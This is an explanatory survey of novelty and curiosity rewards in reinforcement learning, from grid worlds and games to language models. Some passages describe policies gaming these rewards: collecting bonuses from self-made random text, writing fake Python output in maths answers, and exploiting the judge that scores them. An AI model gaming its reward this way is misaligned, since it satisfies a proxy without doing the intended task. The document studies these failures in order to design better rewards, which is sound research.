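*Set reinforcement learning* does change the policy. It gives one score to a whole set of rollouts, and every rollout in the set shares it. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2026), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, use this score:

score of a set = average task reward × diversity of the set

The two parts are multiplied, so a set of varied failures scores zero. In the grid worlds, an agent follows instructions such as opening a red door and then going to a ball. Two rollouts count as different if they visit different sets of rooms, and diversity is the share of rollouts that are distinct, or zero if all visit the same rooms. This measure describes behaviour, since neither the wording of a plan nor the exact steps affect it.

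The table shows success rates as percentages. The count bonus is an ordinary novelty reward for actions the agent has rarely tried in a given situation. It is added to REINFORCE, a basic training algorithm.

| Task | Before training | REINFORCE | REINFORCE + count bonus | Set score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 34.2 | 73.0 | 73.4 | **80.2** |
| Pick up an object | 21.4 | 39.8 | 56.0 | **63.2** |
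| Sequence of instructions | 20.2 | 45.4 | **47.8** | 47.0 |
| Hardest mixed tasks | 20.6 | 33.4 | 36.4 | **45.2** |
| Four rooms | 70.4 | 89.6 | **92.6** | 92.4 |

The set score was clearly better on three tasks and about equal on two. It also kept its advantage when the agents had to start from a different room, where knowing several routes helps if the usual one no longer works. On the first task, the set-trained agent succeeded 60.6% of the time from the new room, compared with 41.3% for the REINFORCE agent.

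The original method has to restart the environment from intermediate points, which takes a lot of compute. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to language models by sampling a group of rollouts as usual, forming smaller sets from them, and giving each rollout the average advantage of the sets that contain it. It also replaces the rooms with strategies, which a small language model identifies by reading the solutions. The descriptor is therefore again a judge's reading of text and has the same weaknesses as semantic classes.

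Sharing the score has an odd effect on failures. Suppose seven of eight solutions use method A and are right, and one uses method B. The table shows the B solution's advantage, using sets of four for the set score. The rows use different scales, so only the signs are comparable between them.

| Scoring | B is wrong | B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | −2.65 | 0 |
| GRPO with an added bonus for rare strategies, weight 0.5 | −2.65 | +2.65 |
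| Set score | **+0.06** | +0.13 |

The set score makes the wrong solution more likely, because that solution adds variety to its sets while the right solutions keep the sets' average reward high. Orney and colleagues want this effect, so that the policy keeps trying promising methods after early failures. But the score also favours hopeless methods, as Song and colleagues' bonus for new answers does. If method A always works and method B never does, a policy scored in sets of four scores highest by using B about a fifth of the time.

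Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems and compared the set score with ordinary GRPO and with an added bonus that used the same judge and classes. The number of strategies among correct solutions fell under ordinary GRPO, stayed level with the bonus and rose steadily with the set score. Both alternatives did worse than the untrained model at 32 or more attempts, while the set score raised pass@k by up to 20%. The pass@k results don't depend on the judge, but the strategy counts come from the same judge that supplied the reward, and Orney and colleagues warn that a policy may learn to exploit it.

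It isn't certain that set methods need a diversity measure at all. *SPIRAL* (2026) trains on sets with an objective that contains none.

### Agents that reach new states

An agent that uses tools gets a response to each action, so the designer can compare those responses as well as the agent's text. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common failure. In ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, trained agents repeat an invalid action until they run out of steps, or walk back and forth between the fridge and the microwave.

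Their remedy is to penalise any step whose observation repeats an earlier one in the same episode word for word. An agent that takes 30 steps and sees 12 different observations receives 18 penalties. Because ALFWorld gives the same message for every invalid action, a second invalid action is penalised even if it differs from the first. The agent gets no bonus for new observations, so it has less incentive to collect irrelevant ones. Dupty and colleagues report higher success rates than recent baselines and fewer invalid and repeated actions, both in ALFWorld and in a simulated online shop.

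One argument for penalising repeated observations is that an agent can avoid the penalty only by reaching a different state, since it controls its actions and not the text that comes back. This is true of ALFWorld's fixed messages, but not of a search tool that replies "no results for" followed by the query, because any new nonsense query produces a new observation. It is also false for a command line that prints whatever the agent types. Pages with clocks or changing advertisements would look new without any effort from the agent. The penalty also discourages sensible repetition, such as checking that a file is still unchanged.

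A designer can instead compare what an agent found with what other agents found. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* tested a bonus for retrieving a unique set of passages and found no benefit. The paper suggests that the bonus may have had little to add because the original model already tried 40–45 different sequences of queries per problem. Rewarding new states may mainly help agents that get stuck.

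*Look Before You Leap* (2026) rewards agents for how many key states, objects and possible actions they discover in an unfamiliar environment. What counts as a discovery is listed in advance, which avoids the question of what is new. Agents receive this reward only in separate exploration runs, and receive the ordinary reward when performing a task. Nonsense queries earn nothing under this scheme, but it requires someone to write the list.

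### Does the designer have to know what matters?

The main objection to behavioural novelty is that a designer must first choose how to describe behaviour. Describing it by final position worked in the maze because the goal was a position, and describing it by room worked in the grid worlds because the tasks involved going from room to room. If the designer already knows which differences lead to a solution, novelty search has less to discover, but otherwise the chosen description may miss those differences.

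In Lehman and Stanley's tests, a designer who knew only that location mattered could have used a coarse grid or the full path as the behaviour descriptor, and the search would have solved the maze with either. Knowing roughly what matters is much less demanding than knowing the route. But their results on an open maze show that a relevant descriptor isn't always enough.

The other reply is to take the descriptor from a model that has already learned what people notice. Tam, Roy and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations*, using agents in simulated 3D houses and cities. Agents rewarded for new images can find novelty in a single room, because the same table looks different from every angle. Tam and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem in which an agent needs some understanding of its environment to recognise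 which views show the same thing, but can gain that understanding only by exploring.

They got around it by comparing views with a model trained on captioned photographs. One version of the bonus works much like novelty search, growing with the distance to the nearest views the agent has already seen in the episode, and differs only in how it measures similarity. Two angles on a table now count as similar because people would describe both as a table. The captioned-photograph model only computed the bonus, and the agent learned to act from scratch. With language-based novelty, agents in the house needed 18–70% less experience or were that much more efficient with it, depending on the task, and agents in the city covered twice the area.

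 (Tam and colleagues state the gain as sample efficiency, meaning how much an agent learns from a given amount of experience.)

A designer who uses a learned descriptor still chooses which differences count, but does so through the training data. A descriptor trained on captions picks up what people mention about photographs, which works well for furniture and streets. It would probably place two screenshots of failed software builds close together, even though the error messages might need different repairs. An agent that writes software needs a descriptor that separates those errors and ignores the colour of the window. A designer can test for this before training by having programmers sort a few hundred pairs of states and comparing their answers with the descriptor's.

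## Can a model earn novelty rewards from its own randomness?

It can, if the reward treats every unfamiliar output as new. A model that prints random digits almost never repeats itself, so a bonus for unrepeated text would keep rewarding it in full. Researchers first met this problem in game-playing agents, which stopped exploring once they found a source of static. Researchers have since proposed several remedies but tested most of them only in mazes and games. In language models, one bonus based on estimated counts improved maths results, but only after its designers stopped it from rewarding irrelevant code.

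### Curiosity as prediction error

A designer can reward an agent for reaching situations it predicts badly. A second network, trained alongside the policy, predicts what will follow each action, and the agent's bonus is the size of the prediction error. The error shrinks with practice, so the agent earns less and less for returning to familiar situations.

Predicting every pixel of an image makes a poor bonus, because much of what changes in an image is irrelevant. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze, which an agent can neither predict nor use. Their *intrinsic curiosity module* therefore trains a network to work out, from two successive observations, which action the agent took. The leaves don't help with that, so the network has no reason to record them. The bonus is the prediction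 error in this network's features:

bonus = (η ÷ 2) × ‖predicted features of the next observation − actual features‖²

Here η is a scaling factor. In a maze from the game *Doom*, with the goal 270 steps from the start, an agent with this bonus always reached the goal, while an agent without a bonus never did. The agent with this bonus still always succeeded when white noise replaced 40% of the image, whereas a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse.

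*Random network distillation* doesn't predict the future at all. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, pass each observation through a network with fixed random weights and train a second network to reproduce the output:

bonus = ‖second network's output − fixed network's output‖²

The second network learns to match the fixed network's arbitrary output only on the kinds of observation it has trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar observation. With this error as a bonus, an agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game whose rewards lie hundreds of steps apart. The best earlier methods that didn't use expert demonstrations or the game's internal state had found about half.

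### A television in the maze

The *noisy-TV problem* is the tendency of a curious agent to stay with a source of randomness because it never becomes predictable. It was mostly a thought experiment until Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built a noisy TV in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They put an agent in a 3D maze of nine rooms and rewarded it for reaching the room farthest from the start. The agent never reached that room in any trial without a curiosity bonus, but typically learned to reach it every time with one.

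They then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently after much longer training. The television slowed both agents that used the intrinsic curiosity module's features and agents that used random features. The module's features had ignored white noise because the agent's actions didn't affect it. With the television, the agent's own action causes the noise, so the screen helps to identify that action.

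Ordinary games contain such traps too. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes one in *Bank Heist*, where the player drives a getaway car between banks in a maze. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves and returns, and the car can drop dynamite that explodes at unpredictable times. An agent trained only on prediction error repeatedly drove in and out, dropping dynamite. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but the agent covered less of the maze. A rising score is therefore poor evidence that an agent is exploring.

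### What data can and can't teach

Surprise has two sources, and only one of them is worth seeking. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that for an ideal predictor:

expected surprise = information gain + irreducible entropy

Information gain is how much an observation reveals about the rules of the environment. It measures the reduction in *epistemic* uncertainty, the kind that more data can remove. Irreducible entropy, or *aleatoric* uncertainty, is the randomness that would remain even if the predictor modeled the rules perfectly.

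Suppose an agent can look at two displays. One always shows the same digit, which the agent doesn't yet know, and the other shows a new random digit each time. If the agent knows which display is which, its surprise in bits divides up as follows:

| Observation | Surprise | Information gain | Irreducible entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed digit, first look | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Fixed digit, any later look | 0 | 0 | 0 |
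| Random digit, any look | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 |

A bonus for surprise keeps rewarding the model for watching the random display, no matter how long it watches. A bonus for information gain rewards it once for watching the fixed display and never for watching the random one, as a designer would want. But computing information gain exactly requires a probability for every possible set of rules, which is rarely feasible.

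Something can also be unpredictable in practice without being random. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) describes a robot arm handling a bunch of keys. The keys obey ordinary physics, but predicting where each one will land is so hard that a curious robot could keep playing with them indefinitely. A software agent could similarly get stuck on a command that returns a cryptographic hash, a scrambled number computed from whatever the agent types. The same input always gives the same output, but no realistic network could learn to predict it.

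### Where the noise comes from in text

A model that answers a single prompt without tools has no outside source of randomness like the television in the noisy-TV problem, because each step only adds the chosen token to the text. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) stress in *Count Counts* that the next state is therefore certain, which leaves only uncertainty about the reward to estimate.

But the policy still draws each token at random, and training can make those draws more random. In effect, the model can produce its own static. How much it earns from this depends on the bonus:

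- A perplexity bonus rewards randomness directly, up to any cap that the designer sets.
- Prediction error is less exposed when the predictor knows which token the policy chose, as it does in Sun and colleagues' CD-RLHF. It then doesn't have to guess the draw. It may still make large errors on strings unlike any it has trained on, and a model can write an unlimited number of those.
- Random network distillation has the same weakness. The fixed network gives every text one correct output, so there is no coin toss to predict, but each random string is still unfamiliar.

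*Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this weakness in a maze where the agent carried the television with it and saw a new image of white noise whenever it chose to watch. Random network distillation did worse there than no bonus. Le and colleagues then added a memory that learns to reconstruct past prediction errors, and rewarded only the errors it reconstructed badly. This raised the score by about 25%, to 0.90, compared with 0.85 for an agent with no bonus.

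Song and colleagues note that Gao and colleagues' i-MENTOR applies random network distillation to language models. It gives its bonus only to wrong answers, which protects problems the model has already solved. But on a problem the model can't solve, the bonus could favour the most erratic wrong answer.

### A million random strings

Suppose a policy earns a count-based bonus of 1/√n for the nth appearance of an output, and it answers each of a million prompts with 20 random digits. There are 10²⁰ possible strings, so the chance of any repeat is about 1 in 200 million. Every string therefore almost certainly earns the full bonus of 1.

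If all such strings form one semantic class, the millionth earns only 0.001. For comparison, the table includes a policy that uses 100 real methods 10,000 times each, always in the same words.

| What the policy writes | Total bonus, counting exact texts | Total bonus, counting classes |
|---|---|---|
| Random 20-digit strings | 1,000,000 | about 2,000 |
| 100 methods, 10,000 times each | about 20,000 | about 20,000 |

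Counting exact texts makes random strings 50 times as profitable as the 100 methods. Counting classes makes them a tenth as profitable.

Bare digits are an easy case because any competent judge would group them together, but random choices can also be part of meaningful text. A policy that picks one of 50 cities, 50 trades and 50 crimes for each detective story can write 125,000 versions of the same plot. If the judge counts each version as a new class, the policy again earns its bonus from random draws.

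### Counting with coin flips

Exact counts are useless for long answers, since nearly all of them are unique, and having a judge compare every answer with every earlier one would be slow. MERCI, the method in *Count Counts*, uses a network to estimate a *pseudo-count*, which also credits an output with earlier visits to similar ones. It treats the text up to each token as a state and works in three steps:

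1. Each time the policy reaches a state, draw 20 random numbers, each either +1 or −1.
2. Train a network to predict these numbers from a language model's internal representation of the state.
3. Square the network's 20 outputs and average them. The result estimates 1/n.

The network can't predict coin flips, so its best prediction is the average of the flips it was trained on for that state. After one visit the average is +1 or −1, so its square is 1. The expected square falls to 1/4 after four visits and 1/100 after 100. Because the network gives similar outputs for similar states, it can estimate counts for texts that never recur exactly.

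MERCI's bonus for random strings depends on which strings it treats as similar. The bonus shrinks if MERCI gives them all nearly the same output, and so counts them as one class, but stays high if it memorises each string separately. MERCI therefore doesn't need a judge, but the designer has less control over which differences count.

MERCI scores a whole answer by averaging the estimates over its tokens and taking the square root. It gives a bonus only to answers that score above the group's average, and it caps the bonus so that it can raise a right answer's advantage by at most half and cancel at most half of a wrong answer's penalty. MERCI applies this cap after GRPO has compared the answers, so the bonus can't make a wrong answer more likely, whereas Dai and colleagues' capped bonus could. The bonus also has no effect when all the answers to a problem are right or all are wrong.

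### Python in maths answers

Zhang, Li and colleagues examined the passages the network rated most novel. They found new lines of reasoning and specialised mathematical terms, but also Python code with its supposed output. The model had no tool for running code, so it had written the output itself.

They therefore filter the bonus in three ways. They keep only the highest-rated 30% of tokens in each maths answer, discard isolated high ratings, and remove the bonus from irrelevant content, such as code blocks, meaningless repetition and rare characters that serve only to raise the bonus. The table shows average results, in per cent, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six maths benchmarks, with k between 8 and 256 depending on the benchmark.

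| Training | Accuracy per attempt | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.5 | 65.2 |
| MERCI without the irrelevant-content filter | 38.9 | 63.8 |
| MERCI without the other two filters | 41.2 | 65.6 |
| MERCI | **42.2** | **67.4** |

(The paper prints 65.8 for GRPO's pass@k, but its six scores average 65.2.)

Without the filter for irrelevant content, accuracy was lower than with ordinary GRPO on all six benchmarks, so the bonus was useful only with a handwritten rule. The rule against code suits maths without tools but would be wrong for a task where code helps. The designers also had to notice the code before they could exclude it, and a model trained for longer might find other irrelevant content that they hadn't anticipated.

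The improvement in accuracy is fairly convincing because it appears on all six benchmarks. The improvement in pass@k is less convincing because it comes entirely from solving four extra problems in two contests with 30 problems each.

MERCI also made Llama-3.1-8B better at writing database queries. On Spider, a set of databases the model hadn't trained on, its single best guess was right 78.0% of the time, compared with 74.7% for GRPO. Pass@16 was 94.6% before any reinforcement learning, 82.9% with GRPO and 85.6% with MERCI, so the bonus recovered about a quarter of the coverage that GRPO had lost.

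### Tools bring the television back

*Count Counts* limits its argument to self-contained tasks, so it doesn't cover models that use tools. A tool that returns random numbers is like a television with a remote control, since each reply is new and the model decides when to ask for one. Live share prices work in much the same way, as does a simulated user if the simulator is another language model that samples its replies.

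Other agents are a mixed case because they have both stable traits and unpredictable moods. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) rewards a language model for learning about the user, including their beliefs, preferences and personality. Under this scheme, a question should earn a reward if it reveals a lasting preference, but not if it only provokes an odd reply. This is close to rewarding information gain, but the designer must decide in advance what there is to learn.

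### Four ways to discount noise

A tool that returns 0 or 1 at random is enough to compare the main remedies. The best prediction is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 every time, so an ordinary curiosity bonus for calling the tool never falls below 0.25.

The intrinsic curiosity module limits its features to what the agent controls. This filters out advertisements that change by themselves, but not the random tool, because the agent triggers the change. In single-turn text, this remedy probably filters out nothing, because the model controls every word. The token chosen at each step appears at the end of the text, so features that identify the action would preserve every random digit.

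**Estimates of irreducible noise.** Mavor-Parker and colleagues train their network to predict how large its error will be, as well as what will happen next. They then subtract the expected noise:

bonus = squared error − η × predicted variance

With η = 1, the random tool earns 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 once the network has learned its variance. Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action that showed a random image in *Space Invaders* and *Super Mario Bros.* Their agents handled this well, while agents using random network distillation or the intrinsic curiosity module were trapped by it. But they warn that the noise estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar situations, which are the ones an exploring agent seeks out. The network could also misclassify something difficult as random and stop rewarding it too early.

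**Disagreement between models.** Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta train five networks on different samples of the agent's experience and use the variance of their predictions as the bonus. At first, the five might predict 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 for the random tool, which gives a variance of 0.07. After thousands of calls, all five predict about 0.5 and the bonus disappears. The method fails when the networks agree on a wrong prediction. In Le and colleagues' maze with the portable television, the agent also did worse with this bonus than with none.

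**Learning progress.** This remedy rewards improvement in prediction instead of error. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, call their version Learning Progress Monitoring:

bonus = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

On the random tool, the previous and updated models do equally well, so the bonus averages zero. If an update halves the error on something learnable, the bonus is log 2, or about 0.69. A separate network estimates the first term, which depends on the previous model's error, because that error could be high or low by luck on a single observation.

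### How well learning progress works

Hou and colleagues first tested their bonus, Learning Progress Monitoring, on pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same image, and a 1 by a random image of another digit. The bonus rewarded both kinds of pair about equally from the start and fell to zero for both after roughly 150 steps. A bonus that subtracts estimated noise took about 400 steps to reach zero and rewarded the random pairs more until then. A bonus for distance from earlier observations rewarded the random pairs more throughout.

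They also used a simulated car in a valley, with an extra control that froze the car and returned random readings. The table gives the percentage of positions and speeds that each agent covered, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic curiosity module | 90.9 | 12.8 | 85.9% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 | 38.5% |
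| Estimated noise subtracted | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60.0% |
| Disagreement | **91.2** | 61.0 | 33.1% |
| Learning progress | 76.5 | **67.0** | **12.4%** |

Learning progress lost the least coverage when noise was present. But its six-point lead over disagreement is well within the variation between runs, and disagreement covered 15 points more without noise. Learning progress is therefore the safer choice in a noisy environment, but perhaps not the better one in a quiet one. Results were similar in a 3D maze, where learning progress led in both noisy versions and roughly matched the best alternative in the quiet version. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for random network distillation.

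### What has reached language models

| Method | Use with language models | What it can still reward or miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | CD-RLHF, on tokens outside the most likely few | strings that the predictor never learns |
| Random network distillation | i-MENTOR, on wrong answers | an endless supply of unfamiliar text |
| Pseudo-counts | MERCI, with filters | clutter that the filters don't cover |
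| Disagreement | Dai and colleagues, among estimates of the expected reward | misses errors that all the estimates share |
| Noise subtraction | none in Mavor-Parker and colleagues' tests, which used images and games | can misjudge noise in unfamiliar situations |
| Learning progress | *MAGELLAN*, for choosing an agent's goals | misses skills that improve too slowly to measure |

Compute requirements explain part of this pattern. *Count Counts* describes ensembles of separately trained language models as needing too much compute to be practical, and Dai and colleagues avoided this by comparing estimates of the reward instead. Measuring learning progress traditionally requires retraining a predictor repeatedly while the agent explores. *MAGELLAN* (2025) uses predictions of learning progress to guide which goals a language-model agent practises, rather than to score the novelty of each answer.

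Elmoznino and colleagues investigated a way to measure progress with less computation. A sequence model can learn from examples in its context without retraining, so they compare how well it predicts later observations with and without a particular earlier one. They reward the earlier observation if it improves the predictions. This worked in their controlled tests. They also prove that, for tasks where each result depends only on the chosen experiment, the reward approaches true information gain as the sequence gets longer.

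Elmoznino and colleagues prove that, in more general environments, no reward built from a finite number of such predictions always matches information gain. Their own reward can go wrong on a web form that generates a random 20-digit reference number and repeats it on the confirmation page. Seeing the first page makes the number on the second fully predictable, which earns the agent 66 bits of reward. An agent that already knows how the form works learns nothing more about it by submitting it again, but it can still collect another 66 bits.

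## Must the new also be learnable and interesting?

Requiring new output to be learnable rules out random noise but still allows endless trivial patterns. Some researchers therefore also require the output to be interesting, and use a language model to judge whether it is. This has worked well for choosing which tasks an agent should practise. Using the judgments directly to reward a language model is riskier, because the model being trained can learn to get high ratings without producing interesting output.

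### Novel and learnable to an observer

A system is *open-ended* if it keeps producing interesting new things without end. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make this precise by adding an observer, who studies the system's outputs in order and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting output T after studying the first t outputs. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

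- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). However hard an output is to predict, a harder one comes later.
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). The more outputs the observer has studied, the better it predicts the ones to come.

Invented errors for a system that designs aircraft show both conditions at work:

| Designs studied | Error on design 2 | Error on design 3 | Error on design 4 |
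|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | | | 1 |

Novelty means that errors rise along each row, and learnability means that they decrease from the top of each column to the bottom. Hughes and colleagues use aircraft designs to show that both properties depend on the observer. A mouse might find every design new but could never grasp the principles behind it, so its errors wouldn't fall. For a student of aerospace engineering, the designs are both new and learnable. An alien with vast knowledge of aircraft could understand the designs but might find nothing new in them.

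A stream of random digits fails the test because, once the observer has learned that all ten digits are equally likely, later digits are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary channels fails instead because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

Hughes and colleagues build interestingness into the observer's measure of error rather than mentioning it separately in the definition. For example, a research student reading a lab's papers tries to learn its methods and ignores its fonts. A designer of novelty rewards therefore still has to decide which differences count. If the measure covers every token, a new writing style counts as something to learn.

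Novelty and learnability also describe a whole sequence of outputs, so neither can score a single rollout. Training needs a *proxy observer*, a part of the system that steers it towards outputs the real observer would find novel and learnable. The proxy could be a model that learns from the outputs, or a language model that judges them.

### Rewarding compression progress

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, takes the first approach. A learner keeps its entire history of experience and looks for ever shorter descriptions of it. Its reward is the number of bits that it saves:

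reward = bits the old compressor needs for the history − bits the new compressor needs for the same history

A constructed example with three sequences of 1,000 digits shows what this favours, assuming that any simple rule takes 20 bits to write down.

| Input | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The digit 7 throughout, a rule the learner already knows | 20 | 20 | 0 |
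| Random digits | 3,322 | 3,322 | 0 |
| One random block of 50 digits, repeated 20 times, not yet noticed | 3,322 | 186 | **3,136** |

In the third case, the learner needs to store only one block (166 bits) and the instruction to repeat it (20 bits). Another thousand digits of the same pattern would earn almost no reward. Schmidhuber makes the same contrast with a robot that sits in the dark or in front of white noise. Both are boring because they leave the robot nothing to discover. Similarly, he says a listener gains little from a song heard ten times in a row or from one too strange to follow.

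The description includes whatever the learner has to store. This is the main difference from rewarding better predictions alone. A learner could memorise the random digits and then predict them perfectly, but it would save nothing, because it would have to store all 3,322 bits.

Progress also depends on what the learner can discover. The digits of π look random to a simple statistical learner, although a very short program generates them all. A learner able to find that program would earn a large reward, while the simple learner would earn none.

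Compression progress deals with noise, but it rewards any regularity, including a pointless one. Suppose a policy takes a 1,000-letter passage that the learner knows by heart and replaces each letter according to a new secret alphabet. Until the learner works out the alphabet, the text costs about 4,100 bits, judging by letter frequencies alone. Afterwards it costs little more than the 88 bits needed to specify the alphabet. The policy could collect about 4,000 bits of reward this way, then pick another of the 4 × 10²⁶ possible alphabets and do it again. (A learner that masters code-breaking in general would stop paying, but a weaker one might not.)

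### OMNI: asking a model which tasks are interesting

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, start from the same problem. An agent that practises whatever it is getting better at could spend forever arranging silverware in slightly new ways. They argue that people can tell such tasks are boring, though nobody has managed to write a formula for what makes a task boring, and that agents given earlier formulas for novelty satisfied them without doing anything worthwhile. Foundation models are large models trained on broad data, which includes a great deal of writing about what interests people, so they may have absorbed people's sense of what is worth learning.

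OMNI chooses practice tasks in three steps:

1. Weight each task by learning progress, here the recent change in the agent's success rate.
2. Tell a foundation model which tasks the agent already does well, and ask which of the others are interesting.
3. Multiply the weight of each boring task by 0.001, then pick tasks at random according to the weights.

The first test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game *Minecraft*. Zhang and colleagues treated 15 of its tasks as interesting, then added 1,023 impossible tasks and 90 boring ones, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one. If the agent were progressing equally on all 105 possible tasks, the interesting ones would get 14% of its practice without the filter and 99% with it.

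BabyAI is a grid world with instructions such as "go to a red ball", and AI2-THOR is a realistic 3D kitchen. The kitchen has no fixed list of tasks, so GPT-4 proposes new ones and writes the code that checks them. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

| Environment | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all 105 possible tasks | 4 | 55 | **82** |
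| Crafter, 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | **14** |
| BabyAI, 1,364 tasks | 1 | 4 | **8** |
| AI2-THOR, no fixed list | 0 | 2 | **13** |

A task counts as learned once the agent's success rate reaches 20% in Crafter and BabyAI and 60% in AI2-THOR. In Crafter, OMNI's agent also learned more of the boring tasks than the other agents, although it hardly practised them. Learning the basic skills well evidently helped with the variations.

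In the first two environments, OMNI did about as well as an agent with a perfect filter. But in Crafter the researchers had created the boring tasks themselves, mostly as obvious repeats, so the result shows that GPT-3 can recognise a repeat, not that it has fine judgement about what is worthwhile. In the kitchen, GPT-4's tasks were both more interesting and easier to learn than the baselines' randomly generated tasks, which were mostly too hard, so the result doesn't separate the effects of the two advantages.

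*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended the method so that a language model also writes the environments, as code for a physics simulator. The model proposes each new task based on similar ones from an archive of successes and failures. When a simulated robot failed to cross terrain with obstacles, for example, the system proposed a course with fewer of them. A later check compares the new task with its nearest neighbours in the archive and discards it if it isn't interesting. In one run that included training, the robots learned 16 tasks and failed at six, and the check rejected one.

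Removing either the archive or the requests for interesting tasks made the tasks less diverse, as measured by how much of an embedding space they covered. The full system also scored higher on a measure of progress that counts tasks that are new, solved and interesting. But that measure uses a foundation model to classify tasks as interesting, so the score partly reflects how well the system's choices match the judgments of a similar model. The code that checked whether the robot had succeeded matched human viewers' judgments only 72.7% of the time.

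### Does what interests people also teach machines?

In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) accept that OMNI works in practice but doubt that it will generalise. People and current AI systems differ in how they learn and what they already know, so a task that would teach a person something may teach a model nothing. A language model has no special insight into what it is about to learn. In fields people haven't explored, human writing may not help it tell a promising direction from a dead end.

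Their alternative is to predict progress from past progress. Compression progress is known only after the learner has paid for the training, which is too late for a system deciding what to train on. They therefore imagine tracking the shortest description of some data as the learner spends more effort on it. The description length falls in sudden drops, one for each discovery. They prove that the best predictor of another drop is the *stagnation length*, the gap since the last one:

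chance of another drop ≈ 2^−(stagnation length)

The formula holds only up to a factor that depends on the length of the data, and it measures the gap in bits of model complexity, not hours. Each extra bit without a discovery roughly halves the chance of another. The size and number of earlier discoveries hardly matter, although existing methods often rely on the size of the latest gain.

These results depend on the kind of data in the world. If short programs generate the data, the learner can expect far more progress than if the data are random strings. If data that are quick to compute are more likely, the theory predicts almost no further progress.

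The proofs involve running times that no physical computer could reach, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran every short program in three simple computing systems, for up to 100,000 steps each. They ran about 120 million programs in one system, 34 million in another and 2.3 billion in the third. In all three, the longer it had been since the last progress, the less progress remained on average. This supports the forecasting rule for the outputs of tiny programs, but they didn't test a learner that used the rule to choose its tasks, or compare the rule with OMNI.

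OMNI describes a case where the two approaches would probably give different answers. An agent that handles delicate objects well has tried many times to peel an egg and never succeeded. If stagnation is the test, the agent should move on. A language model given the agent's existing skills might identify it as nearly ready and needing only more attempts. Herrmann and Schmidhuber partly allow for this, since they accept that a mature system could use a task's content, as well as its own past progress, to predict what it will learn.

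The disagreement is partly about the goal. If an AI system is meant to keep improving itself, its own progress is the natural standard, and human taste is only a rough guide to that progress. If the system writes stories or suggests research ideas for people, a model of what interests them is closer to what the designer wants. Hughes and colleagues also give priority to human observers.

### How well a judge matches human choices

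Mathematicians mark their main results, which gives us a way to check whether language models have absorbed human taste. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, compared a language model's ratings with the main results listed in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked proofs. Shown only the statements, the model ranked a listed theorem above an unlisted one from the same field in 76% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A simple formula based on measurable features, such as the length of the proof relative to the statement, did so in 78% of pairs, and combining the two raised this to 81%.

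The judge did slightly better at finding the main theorems in papers posted after its release than in older ones, so it wasn't just remembering famous papers. Contributors marking main results, curators making lists and people naming theorems also had largely the same taste. A single set of weights on the features kept 91–99% of the predictive power of weights fitted separately to each group.

These findings support OMNI's assumption, at least for mathematics, but other results suggest caution about using such a judge as a reward. When Gangloff mixed real theorems with close variants written by a language model, the judge ranked the real one first in 45% of groups, compared with 26% for random choice. Rollouts for a single prompt are often close variants of each other, so GRPO would rely on the comparisons the judge makes least well.

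The judge was also close to chance at identifying important definitions, at 55%. Counting how often later work used a definition was more reliable, at 68%. A new concept may be the most valuable kind of novelty, but its value often becomes clear only once people use it, long after a training run must score it.

### Whose learning should earn the reward?

If the policy itself is the observer, an output should earn a reward when training on it makes the policy better at something else. Measuring this directly for a batch of 512 rollouts would take 512 trial updates, each followed by a test, to make one real update. Testing the whole batch at once takes much less compute but doesn't show which rollout helped.

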